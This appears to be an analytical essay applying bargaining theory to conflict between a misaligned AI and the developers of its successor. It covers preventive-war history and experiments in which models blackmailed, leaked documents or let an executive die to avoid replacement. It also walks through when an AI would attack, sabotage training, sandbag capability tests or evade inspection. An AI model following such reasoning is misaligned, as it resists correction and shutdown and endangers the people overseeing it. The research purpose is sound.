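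A general rule follows from the same comparison. Let h₁ be the humans' chance of winning now and h₂ their chance once the successor is running. By fighting now, the AI expects (1 − h₁)(1 − c). The most that humans will leave it later is 1 − h₂(1 − c). No later division can prevent war if

(1 − h₁)(1 − c) > 1 − h₂(1 − c).

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 + h₂ − h₁)(1 − c) > 1. Dividing by 1 − c and subtracting 1 then gives

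h₂ − h₁ > c ÷ (1 − c).

If war destroys 20%, the limit is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points. The successor in the example shifts the balance by 40 points, well over the limit.

| Fraction that war destroys | Largest shift that leaves room for peace |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | 50 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

A more destructive war is therefore easier to avoid. If war destroyed a third of everything, an AI with an even chance of winning today would gain nothing by attacking, even if the next system would make a human victory certain later.

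In Goldstein's example, peace is possible with a shift of 10 points. Humans would then have a 60% chance of winning a later war and would expect 48% from it, so they could leave the AI up to 52%, more than the 40% it expects from fighting now. But if humans could dictate the terms, they would offer barely more than the 32% the AI could then expect from war, and an AI that foresaw this would attack now. If the two sides instead split the savings from peace equally, the AI would get 42% and would wait. With an equal split, the AI would tolerate a shift of at most 12.5 points. War may therefore break out well below the 25-point shift that makes it unavoidable.

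### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the period before the successor arrives is too short to matter, so humans have little to offer the AI in the meantime. Suppose a sixth of the value at stake falls within that period. Humans could then let the AI have that sixth and 28% of the rest, for a total of 40%, which is what it expects from war. An AI that cares mainly about the next few years might accept such a deal, but one that wants digits of pi for billions of years would not, because nearly everything it wants comes after the successor arrives. And if humans gave the AI computers or factories as part of the deal, it could become strong enough to stop the successor by force.

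The rule also assumes that humans can't make a binding promise. If they could bind themselves to leave the AI 45% whatever happened later, the AI would have no reason to attack, and humans would get 55% instead of the 40% they expect from war. An ordinary contract would not bind them, because no court could enforce it after a war.

A third assumption is that the AI's goal is proportional. The AI with the satiable goal r ÷ (r + 0.001) is much easier to reassure. An immediate war is worth slightly less than 50% of full value to it, and a guaranteed share of 0.1% of the resources is worth 50%. Humans would gain almost nothing by taking that share back, so their promise to leave it alone would be fairly easy to believe.

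Finally, Goldstein assumes that whoever wins the first war also gets the benefits of the second period. For this to hold in the successor case, a victorious AI must be able to stop the next model permanently.

### An AI that is growing stronger

By the same arithmetic, humans have a motive to attack if the AI is the side growing stronger. Suppose the AI would raise its own chance of winning from 50% to 90% by improving itself and buying more computers. It would then leave humans at most 28%, so they do better by attacking now for an expected 40%. Salib and Goldstein point out that, for the same reason, people who expected AIs to become stronger might act while they still could to withdraw AIs' right not to be shut down.

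Humans may react to much smaller shifts in power when the AI is weak, because switching off a system that can hardly resist destroys little besides the value of its work. If that loss is 5% of what is at stake, humans have a motive to attack when they expect a shift of just over five percentage points. A successor that can do the same work reduces the loss further and also makes an attack more likely to succeed.

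Goldstein adds that the rising side can also start the war. If humans know that the AI will attack before their new model is ready, they have a reason to attack even earlier. Their motive is then preemptive, in response to the AI's preventive one.

When an AI and its human opponents are both growing stronger, the timing of their gains can cause a war even if the gains nearly cancel out. Suppose the AI could gain 30 points by copying itself, and a successor would give humans 40 points. If both changes happened together, humans would gain only 10 points, and peace would be possible. But if the AI were going to copy itself first, humans would have a reason to attack before it did, and if the successor were coming first, the AI would have a reason to attack before it arrived.

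### A successor that would serve neither side

So far we have assumed that the successor will be loyal to the humans who build it. But the present AI is misaligned, so its developers have already failed at least once to give a system the goals they intended. If the successor also had goals of its own, it would be a rival to both the humans and the present AI.

Suppose that war still destroys 20%, and that the successor would have a 90% chance of winning, either for humans or for itself. In the second case, humans and the present AI would each have a 5% chance. Suppose also that the parties avoid war by giving each one what it would expect from fighting and dividing the savings equally. The shares would then be:

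| | Humans | Present AI | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the successor | 50% | 50% | none |
| The successor obeys humans | 82% | 18% | none |
| The successor serves neither | about 11% | about 11% | about 79% |

If both sides knew that the successor would serve neither of them, both would gain by not building it, because each would keep half the resources instead of about a ninth. The present AI would also no longer need to attack humans to protect itself from the successor.

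In practice, people would have to guess whose goals the successor would have. With these numbers, they do better by building it if they think it has more than about a 55% chance of obeying them. Developers who were confident in their new alignment methods might therefore refuse a deal that more cautious developers would accept. The AI faces a similar temptation because it might be able to build a successor that shares its goals, so a deal would have to stop both projects.

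People who were 80% sure that a new model would obey them could expect about 68% of the resources if they finished it in secret. If the AI caught them in time and attacked, they could expect only 40%. They would do better to keep the agreement if the chance of being caught were above about 64%. The AI's threat to attack would be credible, because the AI could expect only about 17% if it let them finish. So inspection could deter secret projects even if it missed a third of them, but it would have to find the others before they were complete.

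Salib and Goldstein suggest that, to help humans check on AIs, the law could require AIs to record what they use computing power for, cooperate with monitors and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An AI secretly training a successor would then have to falsify its records or find unmonitored computers.

The AI would need similar information about humans. A company could let the AI read the records of every large data centre the company owned and compare them with the number of chips delivered and the electricity used. But the AI would still depend on people to tell it about all the data centres, and it would have no obvious way to rule out a secret government project. A promise by one company also wouldn't bind its competitors. The two sides would have to agree on what counted as a successor, because developers could turn the present AI into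 a very different system through many updates.

Inspection can itself shift the balance of power. An AI that knew the location and workload of every data centre would know which ones to attack. People with a copy of the AI's weights could search them for weaknesses. Neutral inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether a forbidden training run was taking place, if both sides trusted them.

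### When the two sides misjudge each other's strength

Even if the balance of power stays the same, the two sides may disagree about it, which Clifton lists as a cause of war. If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, no division can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. The excess over 100% is the same 25 points as in the rule for power shifts.

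Goldstein argues that such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on multiple-choice questions into a chance of winning a war. States that fight each other have often fought before, with weapons that both sides understand, whereas a war with AIs would have no precedent. Weapons that kill people might not damage a computer. Researchers know little about how an AI forms its plans, and it may behave differently in a new situation than it did in tests.

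These difficulties would not matter if both sides made the same mistakes, so Goldstein gives separate reasons to expect disagreement. AIs may analyse evidence very differently from people. People may also refuse to believe that a machine could fight back, in effect putting their own chance of winning at 100%. They would then demand at least 80% of the resources, leaving 20% for an AI that could correctly expect 40% from war. Both sides might also bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody has a good estimate to compare it with.

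A successor makes the problem harder, because the present AI must also estimate the strength of an unfinished system. It might mistake a 10-point shift for a 40-point one and attack needlessly. The developers could let it test the new model, which could reassure it if the shift were 10 points but would confirm that it should attack if the shift really were 40.

### Sudden shifts

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AIs to gain power quickly. More data and computing power have improved language models predictably over many orders of magnitude, and companies have a financial incentive to keep adding both. Models have sometimes gained an ability abruptly as they grew. And AIs that help improve AI could accelerate progress.

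He thinks abrupt gains may be among the most dangerous, and cites Fearon's argument that rational sides can often reach bargains as power shifts gradually. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a fast shift leaves the weakening side less time to build its strength, find allies or reach a settlement. In the two-period model, a slow shift helps only if the stronger side can compensate the weaker one along the way. Four successors that each added 10 points would shift the balance by 40 points. If they appeared within a few weeks, with little time for compensation in between, the present AI would still do better by fighting at the start.

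Goldstein mostly treats AIs as a single side that becomes stronger over time. This makes sense if each generation shares the goals of the last. If it doesn't, an individual AI may be getting stronger relative to humans but weaker relative to the next model. Humans would then fear the growth of AIs in general, while the present AI would fear the next model in particular, which might also be the one humans fear.

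Some bargains would also shift the balance of power themselves. Goldstein's examples are a right for AIs to improve themselves and an off switch that humans control. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes easier to defeat, so it is less able to hold humans to what they promised in return. A partial off switch doesn't solve the problem, because it still shifts the balance partway. A deal to let humans finish a successor in exchange for a guaranteed share for the present AI has the same problem, because the AI can no longer enforce the guarantee once the successor is running.

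### Remedies for war

Many of Goldstein's remedies address the causes he identifies. To reduce disagreement about who would win, he recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, more research into how models work internally, and war games that include AIs. To limit power shifts, he would restrict how fast AI capabilities can grow and how far AIs can improve other AIs. These limits would usually protect humans from the AI, but they could also protect the present AI from its successor. Under the 25-point rule, a limit wouldn't have to stop progress altogether, but it would have to cover secret projects.

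Another remedy, which Goldstein suggests, is to build AIs with a wide range of designs that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to unite against people. This could backfire, because a present AI would have less reason to expect its successor to share its goals, and more reason to stop humans from building it. AIs with similar goals might be more willing to wait, but they would also be more dangerous as a group.

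Goldstein also wants to keep any war limited. He describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. In this assurance game, a side limits its attacks only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies often coordinate on obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating artificial boundaries, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

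Limits on war would save lives if a war broke out, but they could also make one more likely. If they reduced the destruction from 20% to 5%, the largest shift in power that left room for peace would fall from 25 points to about 5. An AI that faced a 10-point shift would then prefer a limited war to any division humans would later accept. Limits on war are therefore safer when combined with limits on how much each new system can shift the balance.

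Goldstein also recommends more trade between humans and AIs, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. Trade can help because a side that benefits from the current arrangement has less reason to demand new terms when it becomes stronger.

### When humans would halt a stronger AI

Even a peaceful bargain may be bad for the weaker side. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when people would be better off with a powerful AI than they were before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI, if an AI could take their land and energy or outbid them for both.

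In Mohseni's model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only in return for what they contribute. If it could produce 70% as much without them, their cooperation is worth 30% of its output, and it will give them at most 30% of the resources. If they need a third of the resources to live as well as before, no trade that benefits both sides will give them enough. Humans can get more if they are able to harm the AI when bargaining fails. If they could destroy a tenth of its potential output, it would give them up to 40%. But a fixed amount of damage matters less to an AI as its output grows.

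People who foresaw this might stop AI development while their position was still good. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. After the first, humans can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI, which keeps the first agreement in place. If they don't, the two sides bargain again once the AI is stronger. Humans halt if the second agreement would give them less than the first. If they would halt at one level of the AI's independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at every higher level.

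Some of these halts are wasteful. The stronger AI might produce enough to make both sides better off, but humans halt anyway because they can't rely on getting their share. Mohseni shows that no wasteful halt would occur if the AI could commit in the first period to giving humans a share in the second. It would promise them at least as much as they would get by halting, and still gain from being allowed to grow.

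An AI that cares enough about people doesn't need to bind itself, but in Mohseni's worked example it might have to care about almost nothing else. Mohseni measures alignment from 0, for an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, to 1, for an AI that cares only about human welfare. The AI's output per unit of resources rises from 2 to 100 between the periods, and Mohseni calculates the outcome for a grid of levels of independence and bargaining power. Wasteful halts occur in 65% of the grid if alignment is 0, in 86% if it is 0.8 and in 43% if it is 0.99. They disappear once alignment is slightly above 0.995. These percentages are shares of the grid, not probabilities.

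A fairly well-aligned AI causes more wasteful halts than an indifferent one because people have more to lose. At an alignment of 0.8, the AI gives people all the resources in the first period. By the second period, AI has made resources more productive, so people would need only 30% of them to do equally well. But each unit now also produces 50 times as much for the AI's own goal, so an alignment of 0.8 is no longer enough to make it give up 30%. This result depends on Mohseni's assumption that the AI's goal is insatiable and becomes more demanding as its capability grows. If the goal were satiable, the alignment people need would not approach 1.

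Mohseni doubts that a binding promise would be easy to arrange, because it would have to constrain an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. Its terms would also reflect the balance of power when the two sides agreed on them, so humans should seek it while they can still halt development. The same reasoning applies to a current AI that fears a successor. That AI would need a binding promise from humans, and would do best to secure it before the new model is ready.

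### Halting an AI that hides its strength

Humans can time a halt well only if they know how capable the AI is. Mohseni considers a case in which they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, since they couldn't tell whether it was aligned. A highly capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests on purpose. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI, and testers catch 40% of AIs that hide their ability. Hiding is then worth 6 to the AI, and it hides if the downsides of hiding come to less than 6.

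If highly capable AIs are rare enough for humans to keep trusting low scores, every highly capable AI hides its ability, whether it is aligned or not. An aligned one may hide its ability because it wants to continue its work. In this model, hiding is therefore no evidence of bad intentions, and a low score doesn't show that an AI is safe. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. This problem complicates Goldstein's proposal to measure capabilities better, because an AI has more reason to spoil a measurement that people will use to decide whether to stop it.

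A halt also requires control over something the AI can't get elsewhere. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups of people can supply what the AI needs, they will underbid one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. A single company that refused to build a stronger AI might therefore achieve little, while a group that controlled the supply of advanced chips could achieve a lot. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite with such control stays better off than before AI until the AI can produce more than 92% as much without the elite's help. The rest of the population needs the AI to be highly aligned well before that point.

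Mohseni treats the AI in both periods as one party with the same degree of alignment, so a halt deprives the first AI of its own future growth. If the stronger AI would be a successor with different goals, the first AI may want the halt as much as humans do. The first AI also can't promise humans a share of the resources on the successor's behalf. Only whoever trains the successor could build such a promise into it, and if the first AI helps with the training, it may try to add a promise to itself.

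## States that let a rival build weapons, and states that struck first

In the bargaining model, a side that expects to become much weaker may do better to fight at once. The United States was in roughly that position from 1945 to 1949. It was the only country with nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union was building its own, and an American attack would never again carry so little risk of nuclear retaliation. The United States waited, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. An AI that could defeat its developers today, but perhaps not their next model, would face a similar choice, though it might not have the same reasons to wait.

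### The American nuclear monopoly

Some American leaders considered attacking first. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, many people came to accept the idea after the Second World War that the country should strike an enemy that appeared to threaten it with a strategic air attack, and this idea influenced planning. But it went against a powerful American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it.

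The best-known advocates of a preventive attack spoke up after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, names Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, Senator John McClellan and General Orvil Anderson, who promoted an attack on the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. Matthews did so publicly in August 1950, and the government disowned his remarks. Studies early in the Eisenhower administration also considered a preventive war.

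TIME's *Background For War* set out the case for attacking in 1950. American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater, even though the United States would probably keep making more bombs each month than the Soviet Union. TIME had written in August 1945 that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. By 1950 most military men believed that the Russians might soon have a couple of hundred, enough to destroy the centres of American industry, and a lead in numbers would then be worth little. An AI that expected to stay ahead of its successor could have the same worry, since the successor might need only enough strength to destroy it.

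*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper from the US Defense Department's files, argues that advocacy of preventive war never got a serious hearing in the United States, and that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Betts, however, writes that people not far below the top of the government seriously considered the later proposals, though these never got very far.

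Open interest in preventive war therefore seems to have grown after 1949, when an attack had become more dangerous. This is odd if leaders were calculating the best moment to strike. Perhaps they took the Soviet programme seriously only once it had succeeded, or perhaps earlier advocates were too cryptic to leave much of a record. It is also hard to tell how much the United States was held back by moral aversion and how much by the difficulty of the task. To stop the Soviet programme for good, it would have had to occupy an enormous country or bomb the programme again each time the Soviets rebuilt it.

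### China's programme and Iraq's reactor

In the 1960s, American officials considered a more limited attack, on the facilities where China was developing nuclear weapons. Betts writes that many people saw Mao, like Stalin before him, as a fanatic whom nobody could deter. The United States held back again, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Both threats changed sooner than the advocates of war had expected. Stalin died in 1953, within a few years of the proposals to attack him. In the early 1970s, Richard Nixon's secret diplomacy turned Mao into a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. Betts concludes that waiting was wise both times. But the good outcomes don't show how risky waiting was. As Betts notes, American bombers were on hair-trigger alert during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Cold War could have ended very differently.

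In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Betts doubts that the strike set back Iraq's weapons programme, though many people think it did and still consider it a good preventive attack for that reason. To make a bomb, a country with a simple reactor also needs a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, or one to enrich uranium, and it isn't clear that Iraq was close to having either in 1981. Within a decade Iraq could enrich uranium, and the strike had done nothing to interfere with that work. Betts finds it hard to tell whether the attack slowed the programme or spurred it on. That depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can observe.

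An AI that destroyed a data centre could face the same problem. The attack would delay one training run, but the developers might respond by building the next model in secret and with more money.

Israel attacked a single site in a country without nuclear weapons. Later attacks had similar targets. Israel bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. The pattern fits the bargaining model, in which a small shift in power is enough to justify an attack if the attacker expects to lose little by it. An AI that followed the same pattern would be more likely to sabotage a training run quietly than to fight humanity. But these are only a few cases, and secret sabotage that worked might never have become public.

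### How often states strike first

Preemptive wars are rare. In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Betts thinks that of these three wars, only Israel's attack in 1967 was clearly the right decision. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, and Israel couldn't keep its reservists mobilised for long without wrecking its economy. The other two wars look like mistakes. China entered the Korean War in 1950 because it feared that American troops approaching its border would keep going, but Betts is almost certain that they would not have. In 1914 the great powers' war plans relied on rapid mobilisation, so once one of them began, the others felt they had to follow.

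Betts argues that preemption has been rare because a state can seldom tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself. An AI that managed its developer's computers might be able to tell, because it could find a scheduled date for its own deletion. That is much better evidence than troop movements seen from across a border. Preemption could therefore be more common between AIs and humans than it has been between states.

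Preventive wars are more common, though harder to count. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) examined the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties. He used databases that classify states as "revisionist" if they want to change the existing order and "status quo" if they don't. When a status quo state attacked a revisionist one, he counted the war as preemptive or preventive. Such wars made up 19% to 33% of the total, depending on the coding rules. His best estimate was 29%, or about 23 wars.

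The databases don't record how soon the attackers expected to be attacked, so Lindley couldn't separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. If Reiter's count is roughly right, most of the 23 were preventive. But Lindley infers a state's motive from its general attitude to the existing order, and a satisfied state can start a war for other reasons.

The attackers in these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, while revisionist attackers were usually at least twice as strong as their victims. Lindley takes this as a sign of desperation. In earlier work, he and Ryan Schildkraut found that states that started wars of any kind won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945.

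Lindley's percentages are shares of wars, so they don't show how often a frightened state attacks. Measuring that would also require counting the times a state saw a rival growing stronger and didn't attack. American restraint towards the Soviet Union and China doesn't appear in his data, because no war followed. An AI that studied only wars would overestimate how often other powers in its position had chosen to fight.

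### Which reasons for waiting an AI would share

Betts's main argument against preventive war is that the harm from starting one is certain, while the enemy's future attack is not. Whether this justifies waiting depends on how likely a later war is and how much worse it would be. Suppose that a war now would leave a state with 60% of what it values, a later war would leave it with 20%, and lasting peace would leave it with everything. The state should expect to do better by waiting if the chance of a later war is below 50%. If a later war would leave it with nothing, that threshold falls to 40%. So a state can gain by attacking even if it isn't certain of a later war, as long as it thinks one fairly likely.

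During the Cold War, the chance of a later war was below any such limit if Betts is right that people overestimated how aggressive the communist powers were. An AI's position could be much worse, because it might put the chance that its company will replace it near 100%. It couldn't count on hostility easing, as it did after Stalin died and when Nixon visited Beijing, because the company would replace it without being hostile to it. Levy, the political scientist whose work on power shifts Goldstein cites, writes that power is the primary issue in the preventive path to war and that specific conflicts of interest are secondary. So settling a dispute over how many hours the AI may spend on pi would do little to prevent conflict if the next model could still destroy it.

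The danger could also pass if the company ran out of money, a new law protected old models, or the successor turned out to be harmless. But AI development leaves less time for such changes. A company might train a successor in months, whereas four years passed between the first American bomb and the first Soviet one, and more than twenty between Stalin's rise to superpower rival and the opening to China.

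No state could threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation before 1949, but the fear of retaliation explains later restraint well. Betts gives another example from 1991, when the United States warned Saddam Hussein of dire consequences if he used weapons of mass destruction. He held them back even as he lost the war. He still had a regime to lose, whereas an AI due for deletion might have nothing to lose. People would also find it harder to make a credible threat against an AI with copies, because they could bomb one data centre and miss a copy elsewhere.

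An attacking AI would also have to deal with copies. Unlike a bomb, a half-trained successor can be copied and stored in several places, and an attack that missed one copy would achieve little. The computers are easier to find than the files. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and an attack on the factories there would delay every successor but also cut off the AI's own supply of chips.

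Allies can make waiting safer because they let a threatened state contain a rival without attacking it. Betts thinks that the other great powers could together have contained Nazi Germany until the regime ended. The AI's allies might be customers who wanted it kept running, or other AIs threatened by the same successor. The AI would struggle to recruit any of them without revealing that its goals differed from its developers'.

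Domestic politics would restrain an AI less than it restrains a state. Betts knows of no case in which international law stopped a government from starting a war it thought necessary. American presidents usually obey domestic law, if only because Congress can remove them. A president also needs officers, officials and voters to go along with a war, any of whom might object. Copies of one AI with the same goal would have no such disagreements, though if the AI relied on human helpers, they might object.

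The evidence from the 1940s doesn't settle whether the United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union mainly out of moral aversion or because defeating it would have meant enormous losses. If moral aversion was the main reason, the American nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to a misaligned AI, which may have no objection to killing people. If the main reason was the expected losses, the case is more relevant, at least to an AI of moderate power.

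Another difference is that the same people control both the present AI and its successor, whereas the Soviet Union never owned the American arsenal. A company can read the present AI's records, change its goals or cut off its electricity, so it may detect an attack early and stop it with little effort. In this respect the AI is less like a state than like a general who hears that his government is about to replace him. He may command the stronger force for now, but his soldiers and supplies belong to the government he would be fighting.

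### Preventive war between states that are building AI

States may soon have to decide whether to attack a rival that is building superintelligence, as they have had to with nuclear weapons. Some argue that this makes war likely because the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. No other country could then make it keep its treaties, which creates a commitment problem and gives its rivals reason to attack before it succeeds.

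In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree that states have fought preventive wars, but they see reasons to doubt that states would fight one over superintelligence. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China, the two leading countries, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

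These reasons could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. They also worry about Taiwan, where a race over AI would add to a dispute that could already lead to war. Like Goldstein, they expect the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles.

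An attack might also be unnecessary, because spies could steal the leader's methods and make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues also cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, though they add that a mistaken fear of losing the deterrent could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors consider preventive conflict likely, while Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND consider it unlikely.

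### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could persuade its rivals not to attack if it seemed to be gaining a decisive advantage. They use "restraint" to mean a strong state's decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if it easily could. They worry partly that a rival might attack to prevent an advantage that was never technically possible.

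A country's promise is hard to rely on for two reasons. A penalty for breaking it that looks severe now may seem trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. The country's intentions can also change, because elections bring in new leaders and the same leaders may want different things once nobody can stop them.

States sometimes prove their intentions by sacrificing something they can't recover, but this wouldn't reassure a rival considering a preventive attack. Suppose that avoiding the attack is worth 60 to a peaceful state and 100 to an aggressive one, which plans to conquer everyone later. Both would sacrifice 50 to look peaceful, so the rival couldn't tell them apart. If looking peaceful required a sacrifice of 70, only the aggressive state would make it. Public promises work somewhat better because breaking them damages a state's reputation. But American voters might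 not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a dominant country might not care what other governments thought.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that a state loses only if it attacks. If conquest were worth 40 to the aggressive state, a deposit worth more than 40 would remove its motive. The United States could put many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. It isn't clear how large the deposit would have to be, and a country with a decisive advantage might try to take the chips back by force. But it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

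The United States could also try to make conquest impossible, for instance by building only AIs that lacked dangerous abilities or refused to use them. But no one yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that every AI they knew of had these limits and that secret data centres held no others. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then turned into weapons.

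Smaller measures are more practical but weaker. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or write that principle into the documents that describe how its AIs should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-enabled attack that involved no soldiers and lasted only an afternoon. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by leading them to think such weapons were close.

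Patell and Guest doubt that any of these measures would satisfy a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that American leaders wanted to use it. Real rivals would be less certain. If a government would attack only when it put the chance of being destroyed above 30%, measures that lowered its estimate from 35% to 25% would prevent the attack. The measures might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

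The same calculation applies to an AI deciding whether to let its developers finish a successor. The developers would only need to convince the AI that harm was unlikely enough to make waiting the better choice. A deposit that they would lose by deleting the AI might help, but the AI would need a third party that both sides trusted to hold the deposit.

Successors are also a problem for Patell and Guest's own proposals. An AI that refused to help conquer other countries might still help build a newer one that agreed to. They suggest that each system could refuse to work on the next unless the next carried the same guarantee. Such a safeguard would be extremely difficult to build, and it would make AIs harder to correct if the original guarantee contained a mistake. In the wrong hands, it could also make malicious principles as permanent as good ones. A misaligned AI building its own successor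 could use the same method to pass on its goals.

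## Experiments on models that face replacement or conflict

Researchers have tested how language models respond to replacement by staging situations in which a model learns that a successor will soon take its place. The main early experiment is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025.

### A model that learns of its replacement

Each model plays Alex, an AI that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that an AI with that outlook will replace Alex later that day. Other emails reveal that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair, so the model could blackmail him.

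The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In a second version, the instructions set no goal, and the emails described the new AI as a better performer with exactly the same priorities. In a control version, the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. These are the blackmail rates for nine of the models, all of them now old:

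| Model | Assigned goal, replacement opposes it | No assigned goal, replacement has the same priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% |

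An AI that cared only about its goal should accept replacement by a better successor with the same goal. GPT-4.1 fits this prediction, since it often resisted a successor with opposing goals but never one with the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 resisted both kinds of successor almost equally often, which doesn't fit the prediction.

The researchers gave the replacement different priorities and also removed GPT-4.1's assigned goal. GPT-4.1 may have stopped blackmailing because the replacement's new priorities removed the conflict, or because it no longer had instructions to pursue any goal. A better test would keep the assigned goal in both versions and change only the replacement's priorities.

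The models' written reasoning suggests several motives for resisting a successor with the same priorities. Some models hardly considered the successor and argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. Some doubted the claim that the successor shared their priorities, which they could not check, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. Anthropic suspects a combination of causes. Even an AI that cares only about its goal would have reason to doubt a claim it could not check, so a developer who wanted such an AI to accept replacement might have to let it inspect the successor.

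In a separate scenario, a model at a military contractor could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its assigned goal. The emails guaranteed that nobody would shut it down or restrict it. All 16 models still leaked the documents, at rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. Claude Opus 4 did so in 57% of runs, compared with 96% when it also faced replacement. The threat of replacement was therefore probably part of its motive, but the conflict over goals was enough by itself in more than half of the runs.

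The researchers also built a much more contrived scenario, in which a model could prevent its replacement by letting the executive die in an emergency. Nine of the ten models they tested let the executive die at least sometimes. The rate was 7% for GPT-4.5 and 94% for DeepSeek-R1.

All the replacement scenarios test preemptive action, since the company has already decided to replace the model and will do so within hours. Anthropic notes that a model might also act preventively, against a threat that isn't yet imminent, but the experiment didn't include such a case. In terms of Salib and Goldstein's game, the humans have already chosen to attack. Alex gains nothing by holding back and has little left to lose, so even a high blackmail rate is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it still had a peaceful future to protect.

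### How much depended on the wording

*Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, as saying that he went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail someone and was shocked when the same prompts worked on other companies' models. High rates for the Claude models used in that search are therefore unsurprising. The rates for the other companies' models are better evidence of a general tendency, though still only in a scenario designed to produce blackmail.

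The emails also ruled out most alternatives to blackmail. They implied that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that any successor would make the same decision. Anthropic acknowledges that placing so many important facts together may have encouraged the models to use all of them.

Later work at Google DeepMind attributed much of the scheming to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that without such language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing. The DeepMind team added that companies almost never use such language in real prompts. This explanation doesn't fit well with the second version of Anthropic's experiment, which set no goal but still ended in blackmail in a third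 of the runs. Newer models may behave better, or other parts of Anthropic's scenario may have pushed the models toward blackmail.

*SchemeArena* (2026) also finds that goals strongly affect scheming. The researchers tested five AI agents, switching several possible causes of scheming on and off. Adding a long-term goal increased scheming the most, bringing every agent to a high rate. Some scheming remained with every cause switched off. Agents built on Alibaba's Qwen models schemed nearly every time after only a light hint about strategy, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints. Pressure often led agents to reason about scheming without doing it, and some agents schemed without mentioning it in their reasoning, so researchers who read only the reasoning would get false alarms and also miss real cases.

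Direct orders helped somewhat in Anthropic's study. When the instructions told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it blackmailed the executive in 37% of runs instead of 96%. A similar order about confidential information reduced leaks from 96% of runs to 75%.

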